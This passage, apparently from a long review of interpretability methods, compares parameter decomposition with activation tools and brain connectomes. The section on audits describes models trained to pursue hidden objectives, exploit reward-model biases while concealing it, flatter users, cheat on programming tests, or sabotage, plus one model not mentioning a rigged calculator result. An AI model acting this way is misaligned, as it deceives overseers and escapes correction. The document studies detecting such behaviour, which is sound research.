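If removal does work in any combination, explanations of single predictions can be added together. Suppose one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and a second set for the output on another. The two sets combined still give the right output on both texts, because the extra pieces don't change either output. In principle, researchers could then start with individual predictions, go on to explain how the model closes brackets or chooses pronouns, and eventually cover the whole model.

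The requirement should also prevent feature splitting, in which a dictionary method that is allowed more features replaces one broad feature with many narrow ones. At the extreme, splitting produces the lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number of pieces, and it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them every time. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were allowed. This is fairly good evidence that VPD isn't splitting features.

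A geometric check that compared the directions written to in different runs is less convincing. In a small transcoder, 57% of features had more than one match in a transcoder eight times the size, compared with 2.7% of VPD's pieces at the same size ratio. But VPD's pieces from separate runs don't resemble each other much, so multiple matches would be rare whether or not the pieces split.

### From toy networks to a language model

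The method went from toy networks to a language model in a little over a year. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Each component could span the whole network, so a hundred components needed a hundred times the network's memory. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the top few, and trained their sum to reproduce the original output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including one that stores more features than it has dimensions. But researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input needs, and gradient estimates are often poor. The method also tested only one combination of components per input, the top few with all the others removed.

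*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the whole-network components with rank-one pieces, the gradient estimates with learned importance scores, and the fixed number with random masks. The new method recovered the mechanisms in the same toy networks and in two harder ones where the earlier method had failed. However, it splits a mechanism that spans several layers into several pieces, which someone has to group afterwards. This was easy in the toy networks because the right groups were already known.

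*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapts the stochastic method to text. The original importance function scored each position in isolation, so it could give both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same score, even though the second probably matters more to what comes next. The new function also takes the surrounding tokens into account. Christensen and Smith tested the method on a toy model that had learned to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy whatever followed it. They found one piece in each of five of the model's six query, key and value matrices, and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the copied token.

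They also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. The model needed 96 pieces for the two together. Suppressing one piece that was active on "obe" and another on "Bryant" made "basketball" much less likely but barely affected the other sentence. Suppressing the piece for Woods stopped the model from reliably linking him to golf, though it could still name him as the most famous athlete in golf. However, two sentences leave most of GPT-2 unused. Christensen and Smith point out that a decomposition can then write new computations into the unused weights instead of finding the ones the model has, and they added a loss term to discourage this.

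Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the adversary in 2026 because random masks were too weak a test in a real language model. When training used only random masks, an adversary could find permitted masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

### What the decomposition kept

Their language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. The model needs an average of 205 pieces per token, or 2.1% of those in use.

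How well this works depends on which pieces are left on. In the table, prediction error is the usual training loss, measured on new text. Compute recovered is the share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same error.

| Weights in use | Prediction error | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, no remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
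| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Pieces masked by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 takes the model back to where it was 12% of the way through training. Most of what it learned after that point is missing from the pieces labeled necessary by VPD. Random masks do better because they leave the pieces labeled unnecessary on at about half strength, so those pieces do contribute something. In earlier work that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the comparable figure was 10%. VPD gets a similar figure while masking every layer, but the two models are so different that this comparison is only a rough guide.

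Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the prediction error less for any given number of active parts, however they counted the parts. But the comparison somewhat favored VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output and transcoders normally train to imitate each layer separately. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, VPD no longer did better. With 16 features active per layer, the best of these transcoders added about 0.23 to the prediction error in the setting they had trained for, and VPD added about 0.42.

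The transcoders did well only in that setting, though. Those trained on the original model's activations added 2.9 to 3.5 when they were given activations that earlier transcoders had altered. Those trained on altered activations failed on the original ones, apparently because they had learned to compensate for each other's mistakes as well as to do what the MLP layers do. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. For anyone who wants the model's own mechanism, this stability probably matters more than the lead that VPD lost.

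To test whether the pieces are interpretable, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which the network needed a given piece and one on which it didn't, then asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features and better than the features of transcoders trained on the final output. These results exclude importance scores below 0.1, which hardly affect the predictions.

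Some pieces also have roles that are easy to test. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both needed on more than 96% of tokens, seem to make the model attend to the previous few tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. This is much better evidence that a computation can be spread over several heads than the fact that pieces have weights in all of them.

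### Six pieces or 150

The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would preserve this prediction, once without an adversary and once with one.

Without the adversary, they found a set of six pieces that are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next position. The other two detect the verb "lost" and raise the score of pronouns that could follow it. With only these six pieces on, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model. The six pieces they found for "The prince lost his crown" make the model predict "his" for the princess too, which suggests that the male pronoun is a default that the model has to override.

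But when an adversary could switch the other pieces on and off, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, so the six pieces were enough to produce the word only when the others didn't interfere. The search with the adversary kept 150 pieces, including nearly all of the two short pathways, and the probability of "her" under attack fell only to 0.443. The rest of the 150 presumably include many that suppress other words, but nobody has worked out what all of them do.

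Drori found something similar in weight-sparse models, where pruning produced small, accurate circuits that misrepresented the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the work that finds circuits by masking. If they are right, people should be suspicious of a short, readable circuit that beats the full model at its own task.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece is a mechanism, someone should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of these pieces, they replaced the output direction with the one that raises the score of the token "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

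The hand edit was compared with LoRA adapters (small low-rank additions to a weight matrix) trained to make the same change while altering other predictions as little as possible. Compared with the hand edit, adapters trained on only 10 examples had smaller side effects on nearby tokens but larger ones across the whole dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit in both cases.

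Ordinary training outperformed the hand edit once there was enough data. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they cherry-picked the task because the model had pieces devoted to it. But this was the first editing method they tried, and the adapters got some benefit from VPD, since their training examples were the places where the chosen piece mattered. The edit is reasonable evidence that this piece does what it seems to do, but not yet a reason to edit models this way when labelled examples are available.

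### Where it breaks down

The biggest problem is that a determined adversary can still break the decomposition. During training, the adversary takes only a few steps at a time. In a separate evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues gave it more:

| Adversary's steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

These masks weaken only pieces or remainders that VPD had scored as at least partly unnecessary. By 320 steps, the predictions are unrelated to the original ones.

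Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. In a network that uses superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise, and the noise normally cancels out. An adversary that removes only the circuits with negative noise can make the remaining noise add up to something large, even though the model wasn't using any of those circuits. To make this harder, the evaluation forced the adversary to use the same masks on all 128 texts in a batch, so noise peculiar to one text is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The main reason to demand robustness was so that explanations of single predictions would add up to an explanation of the model, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness that requires.

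VPD also doesn't yet produce an algorithm. For the princess and bracket-closing examples, it gives an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each piece influenced later ones on a particular text, but nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. The influences are estimates from gradients, which tend to be too low when an attention head already puts all its attention on one token. A piece that reads the output of an MLP's hidden units also still depends on thousands of nonlinear functions, each of which can mix many earlier pieces. Nonlinearities therefore remain an obstacle, as they are for simple weight multiplication. A rough, preliminary measure of how often pieces act strongly on the same units suggests that most pieces don't interfere much with each other, which would help.

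VPD also does not find the same pieces each time it is run. Across runs that differed only in their random starting point, the average similarity between a piece and its closest match was 0.28, where identical pieces would score 1 and untrained pieces score 0.01. On the directions they write, VPD's pieces scored 0.48 and ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81.

Even the three-input network has more than one good split. The two 1s in its bottom row can move from the h3 piece to the other one:

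```
1  1   0       1  1  0       0  0   0
1  1   0   =   1  1  0   +   0  0   0
1  1  10       1  1  0       0  0  10
```

In both splits, the network needs the left piece on six of the eight inputs and the right piece on one, so we can't choose between the splits by counting necessary pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models also have a whole space of equally good decompositions. If they're right, it's harder to say that any one decomposition is *the* set of mechanisms.

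### Larger models

A model with 67 million parameters is smaller than GPT-2 small, which was released in 2019. *Weights Read and Write Features* applied a related method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. ASPD learns a sparse dictionary of activation features and ties one rank-one piece to each feature, so a piece is on exactly when its feature is on. It also trains each piece to reproduce the output of the matrix it belongs to, whereas VPD has to learn from changes at the model's final output, many layers later.

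The comparison covered one matrix in each of three models. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model picked the odd text out 62% of the time for ASPD's pieces and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for VPD's. VPD's pieces were also largely redundant, with an average overlap of 0.44 in the tokens they responded to, against 0.03 for ASPD. Giving VPD the same local training signal improved it, but it still did worse than ASPD. In GPT-2 small, ASPD found pieces that match the known steps of a well-studied circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

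These numbers count against VPD in larger models, but poor tuning could account for some of the gap, since VPD has about half a dozen settings that usually need adjusting for each new model. ASPD also gives up some of what made VPD attractive. Its training objective has no term that makes the pieces add up to the original weights, and it leaves out the tests of independent removal, because adding them gave mixed or negative results. Without them, the method has little to prevent narrow, memorised pieces like those in the lookup table, beyond the need to imitate the matrix with a limited dictionary. Nobody has yet shown a decomposition of a whole multi-billion-parameter model that passes VPD's stricter tests.

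### Where the activations come in

VPD's successes don't count as successes for static weight analysis, even though its pieces consist of weights, because the network that scores the pieces takes activations as its input. For each token, this network receives the values that enter all 24 matrices, 27,648 numbers in total, and it can also use the rest of the text. Its dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain.

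The pieces also depend on data, so this method and its earlier versions are all data-informed weight analysis. Four of the five training terms require running the model on text, and the training run used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on. Among the earlier versions, the attribution-based method calculated gradients on each example, and the stochastic method scored each piece from the activations it reads.

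One query piece in the second layer shows why it would be hard to leave out the activations. The piece activates strongly on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes first, as in "it is" or "there seems". Attention requires a query and a key that match, and without one of those earlier words there is no matching key. The weights are enough to identify the two keys that match this query piece, by multiplying it by each key piece, but only the text determines whether a match is present. Even the measure that Bushnaq and colleagues call "static interaction strength" uses one fact from the data, the typical sign of each piece's activation, because the weights don't show whether a match will usually raise or lower attention.

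*Weights Read and Write Features* argues that this dependence on activations is necessary. A matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and the weights alone don't determine which decomposition corresponds to what the model does, so activations have to supply the missing constraint. The paper also treats transcoders as a special case of parameter decomposition, which leaves little distinction between weight analysis and activation analysis.

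The drawback is that VPD loses the main advantage of starting from weights, which is that they cover every possible input. None of the five terms rewards isolating a mechanism that never matters in the sample, as with h3 when x3 is always 0.

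## The case for recording activations

Researchers who start from activations don't see this dependence on data as a drawback, because they think weights have no meaning until someone knows what the inputs are. The same weights can be safe on one problem and unsafe on another, so nobody can tell from its weights whether a classifier that separates A from B is dangerous without knowing what A and B are. They add that activations have far fewer dimensions than weights, and that safety questions are mostly about what a model does on the inputs it will really receive.

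The argument about identical weights holds for the three-input network. Suppose x1 and x2 are heat sensors, x3 is a fire alarm, and the network opens a water valve by y turns. Suppose also that the pipe bursts if the valve opens more than 2 turns, which happens exactly when both sensors and the alarm are on. In a building where nobody has connected the alarm, x3 is always 0, so y never exceeds 1 and the same weights are safe.

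However, this argument supports knowing about the inputs, which is not quite the same as recording activations. On (1,1,1), the hidden units are 2, 1 and 0.5 whatever x3 stands for, so neither the activations nor the weights show whether x3 is a fire alarm or a backdoor trigger. Recording helps because it requires real inputs, which a researcher can go back and check. If h3 was above 0 three times last year, the researcher can look up those occasions and find that there was a fire each time. Neither kind of analysis shows what a network lacks; for example, neither shows that this one should have an input for whether anyone is inside the building.

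Activations have fewer dimensions than weights for a single token, but not over a long text. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 28 million weights outside its embedding, and 27,648 numbers enter its weight matrices for each token. That is about 1,000 weights for every activation, so a recording of more than about 1,000 tokens contains more numbers than there are weights. The more important advantage of recording activations is that researchers know which text produced each number and can compare the two.

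### Dictionaries, graphs and probes

Sparse autoencoders are the standard tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. They rely on superposition, an idea that Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, traces to neuroscience, perhaps as far back as 1997. The autoencoder takes an activation vector h, turns it into a long list of feature strengths f, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

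```
f = ReLU(E·h + b)                        strength of each feature
ĥ = D·f + c                              reconstruction of h
L = |h − ĥ|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)    loss
```

E, D, b and c are the autoencoder's own parameters, and each column of D is one feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature strengths, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets how much this penalty counts. The directions have to keep a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns of D. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature.

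The three-input network shows how much this can achieve. With x3 at 0, its hidden activations are always (0,0,0), (1,0,0) or (2,1,0). An autoencoder with two features can rebuild all of them exactly, with at most one feature active at a time:

```
f1 = ReLU(h1 − 2·h2)    direction (1, 0, 0)    exactly one of x1, x2 is on
f2 = ReLU(h2)           direction (2, 1, 0)    both are on
```

(A real autoencoder would scale the second direction to length 1.) The first feature is exclusive-or. The raw activations alone don't single out the combination h1 − 2·h2, but the autoencoder finds it by favoring few active features, without using the output weights. So the four arguments against decomposing a layer's activations in isolation are weaker in some cases, because the simplest summary of the activations sometimes does include what the network computes.

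A transcoder has nearly the same loss as an autoencoder, but it reads a layer's input and tries to reproduce the layer's output, so it models what the layer does rather than what is present at one point. Researchers can then link the active features into an attribution graph for a single prompt, much as Bushnaq and colleagues did with pieces of weights. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to investigate a false report by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model an easy sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was already active before the model called the calculator, outweighed a feature for 92 on the calculator's result.

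A probe calculates the probability of one chosen property from a weighted sum of the activations h, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). It learns the weights w and bias b from labelled examples. In the three-input network, a probe with w = (1, −2, 0) and b = −0.5 detects exclusive-or. Probes take little enough compute to run on every token, but they can detect only properties that people have labelled.

### Putting activations into words

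Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations directly, an approach that goes back at least to work by Pan and colleagues in 2024. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the method adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

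```
h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|
```

The oracles were trained on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and guess the words before or after a recorded passage. One test used 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word didn't appear in the prompt, but the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a test with secret instructions in a larger model, the margin was smaller, 59% to 52%. On two of three such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best method that didn't use the model's internals, which was to have the model continue a user's message beginning "The secret is".

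An oracle's answers can be hard to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't good evidence that the concept is absent.

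The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't need a question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser AV, turns an activation into a short text. A second copy, the reconstructor AR, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training makes the round trip as accurate as possible:

```
L = average over activations h of |h − AR(AV(h))|²
```

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that English replaces the learned dictionary, so nobody has to label features afterwards. But nothing in the formula explicitly rewards readable or faithful text, a concern that *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also raises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable mainly by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude. In some early runs without this step, the text turned to gibberish even as the reconstructions improved.

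The method's most useful result so far may be explaining a bug. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it, so the team suspected faulty training examples. They found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. However, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone, and could do the same for the other three published case studies examined in the paper.

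The descriptions also contain a lot of false detail. For a text about Korean history, one named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor distinguished the true account of an activation from accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four claims falsified, the monitor chose the true account only 56 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So a monitor can reliably match a description to its activation, but readers can't rely on the description's individual claims.

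Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that the small model Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still by reading only the text, so a stronger model can get some of the information in a weak model's activations without using them.

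### Audits of models with hidden objectives

A safety auditor mostly needs to find behaviors and goals that a model won't admit to. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a blind test of whether people can do this. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models (the models that score answers during training) share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the Claude model to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding that it was doing so. Three of four teams of researchers discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

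Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and nobody can play the game twice. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, inspect features and search training data. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. Feature inspection and data search were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fictional documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way to search the training data, which wouldn't help an auditor without that data.

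Natural language autoencoders did better under this restriction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using them found the implanted objective 12 to 15% of the time without access to the data that had implanted it. Agents without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Agents with the autoencoders still failed most of the time, and the result depended on the layer. Output from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned biased reward models, but output from one for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

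The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information from the fictional documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was given, so the result can't be credited entirely to activation analysis.

AuditBench allows a much broader comparison with methods that don't use a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model using chat and at most one other tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

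With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked without internals. The best of them, at 58.0%, had a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped in only one of the four training set-ups:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of adding an activation tool |
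|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Imitating good answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Imitating good answers | About 0 |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Reward for good answers, penalty for confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behaviour | Reward for good answers, penalty for confessions | −3.8 points |

The models in the bottom row were the hardest to audit, and no tool raised success on them by more than 2.1 points over chat.

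Sparse autoencoders helped in individual cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and an agent using chat alone found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs when it had sparse autoencoder features about AI governance to follow up. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14, but two methods that didn't use the model's internals each reached 15.

The agents' behaviour partly explains the poor averages. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable agent would probably make better use of the same features. Even so, the AuditBench results give an auditor little reason to start with activations when varied prompting is available.

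Auditors can sometimes identify saboteurs from behaviour alone. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that a researcher using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones within two hours. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal. Activations should matter more for models that conceal their aims better, but AuditBench found the tools least useful on those models.

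All of these audits used planted behaviours, which may not resemble natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) varied the training method for such test models and found that it strongly affects how easy a planted behaviour is to read. A tool's good score on one set of test models may therefore reflect how those models were trained more than how well the tool works.

### Does the network use what the tools find?

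A researcher can sometimes read a property from activations that the network doesn't use. In the three-input network, the autoencoder's second feature, f2, correctly detects when x1 and x2 are both on. But adding one unit of its direction, (2, 1, 0), to the hidden activations changes the output by 2 − 2·1 = 0. By contrast, removing f1 on the input (1,0,0) changes the output from 1 to 0.

Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, answers that researchers implicitly count something as a representation only if it plays a part in the mechanism, which is why their papers include interventions. The standard intervention is activation patching, in which researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes accordingly. On (1,1,0), the three-input network outputs 0. If we copy in h3 = 0.5 from a run on (1,1,1), the output becomes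 5, so h3 accounts for the whole difference between the two outputs. Patching can show this only if we already have a recording in which h3 is above 0.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervene on a model by editing descriptions of its activations. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation just after that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time.

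This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but a second experiment is harder to explain that way. The model's instructions said even numbers earned a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and adding a random vector instead had less effect. The edited text didn't ask for odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something about the reward that influenced the model's choice. The evidence is limited, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur in Anthropic's public version of the model.

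Interventions can also expose a replacement model that computes something different from the original. Suppose (1,1,1) is so rare that the two-feature autoencoder never learned a feature for h3. It then rebuilds the activation (2, 1, 0.5) as (2, 1, 0). This is a good reconstruction by the usual measure, since less than 5% of the squared length is missing. But applying the output weights to it gives 0 instead of 5. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a similar gap in two language models that judged ethical dilemmas. Reproducing the activations that an altered prompt would have caused wasn't always enough to reproduce the altered answers, and training to match the model's output probabilities worked better. Training on outputs is only a partial solution, since Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained on a model's final output can learn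 to compensate for each other's mistakes.

The objection that activation analysis depends on training data is harder to answer, because no intervention can reveal a feature the dictionary doesn't have. Defenders of activation analysis can fairly reply that parameter decomposition also learns from data, and that its pieces varied more between runs than transcoder features did on the measure Bushnaq and colleagues applied to both. An auditor can also collect texts that resemble the dangerous situations. But this requires some idea of what those situations are, and a hidden objective is dangerous partly because nobody yet knows which situations to look for.

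Interventions show that some of what the tools find affects behaviour, but not that someone can read the cause of a behaviour from a recording. Karvonen and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with thousands of odd behaviours that models produce without any special training. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and predicted whether a proposed change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Natural language autoencoders stated that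 one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

Opus could not run the altered prompt or intervene on activations, since either would largely have given away the answer. This makes the test hard, but an auditor who has a recording and can't construct a clean comparison is in the same position. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they asked whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Descriptions became more useful for this during the first 100 training steps and then stopped improving, and adding activations from more layers and positions didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations on one prompt may contain little information about what the model would have done on another. Karvonen and colleagues think better tools might still find the missing connection in the activations, but they also think finding it might require access to the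 weights or circuits.

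## The case for needing both: what brain wiring diagrams predicted and missed

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether they can understand a brain from its wiring or need to record its activity. In a few small animals, they can now map every neuron and every synapse, the contact through which one neuron signals to another. This map, called a connectome, covers the whole system and doesn't depend on what the animal was doing, like a trained network's weights. But it shows only how many synapses link two neurons, not how strongly one affects the other, so it is closer to a network's architecture with rough guesses at the weights.

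The first connectome was of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers spent a decade tracing its neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images, and published the map almost 40 years ago (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). Better microscopes and AI have since let researchers map the nervous system of the fruit fly, which has about 400 times as many neurons and 7,000 times as many synapses.

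People who expect a lot from connectomes often cite research on how flies see motion. Two families of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to movement in particular directions. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Loesche and colleagues, 2025) describes how early maps of a small piece of the visual system showed that different kinds of neurons connect to different places along the branches of T4 and T5. This suggested several ways the cells might tell one direction from another, and physiologists spent about a decade testing them. But they already knew that T4 and T5 detect motion. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) points out that successes like this came after recordings had identified what the circuit does, and that predicting an unknown function is a stricter test.

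Sceptics point out that connectomes leave out a lot of information. A connectome doesn't directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron. Researchers can often infer this from the chemical a neuron releases, but the same chemical can excite or inhibit, depending on the receptor. Many connectomes also omit direct electrical connections. Other chemicals in the brain can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. The same wiring can therefore support several kinds of activity, which is a form of degeneracy. Even Kyllmann and Keesey, who are enthusiastic about connectomes, conclude that the connectome was necessary but rarely sufficient in the fly studies they review.

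### One worm neuron at a time

The worm should be the easiest place to show that wiring is enough, because its brain is tiny and its connectome is the most mature. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons carry one protein that activates the neuron when light hits it and another that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a brief pulse of light at one neuron in the worm's head and filmed the responses of the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

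The wiring partly predicted which neurons responded to each other. Directly connected neurons were the most likely to respond to each other, and the chance of a response fell as the number of steps between neurons grew. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

Counting direct synapses is a crude way to use a connectome, though, since a signal can also reach a neuron by roundabout routes. So Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from its synapse count, estimated whether it excites or inhibits from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, after multiplying all the predictions by whichever single number made them fit best. The measure of fit was R²:

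```
R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors of always guessing the average)
```

A perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, and guessing the average response for every pair gives 0. The simulation's R² was below 0, so it predicted the size of responses less accurately than guessing the average would have. Still, pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

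One possible reason is that synapse counts are bad estimates of connection strength, or that some of the signs were wrong. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY by releasing a different substance. To see how much this mattered, Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, allowing only connections that are in the connectome. The fit improved but was still poor, even though the simulation was tested on the same responses it had been fitted to. Under their simplifying assumptions, no choice of weights on the known wiring could account for the measured responses.

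### Signals outside the wiring

The other possibility is that neurons influence each other by routes that the connectome doesn't include. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides into the surrounding fluid, and these drift to any neuron with a matching receptor, whether or not a synapse links the two. Randi and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other signalling chemicals in this way. If the missing signals were part of the problem, the mutants should match their wiring diagram better than normal worms do. They did, but the fit was still poor, so signals outside the synapses explain only part of the failure.

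The neuron RID is the clearest case. It has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms, so the wiring probably doesn't explain the responses.

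Randi and colleagues searched for other pairs that responded in normal worms and reliably failed to respond in the mutants. They found 53, which is probably an undercount because the search would miss pairs that communicate both through synapses and outside them. These signals were about as fast as the rest, and some took less than a second. Neuroscientists had mostly studied neuropeptides as a slow influence on how excitable neurons are, which would have been easier to leave out of a simulation.

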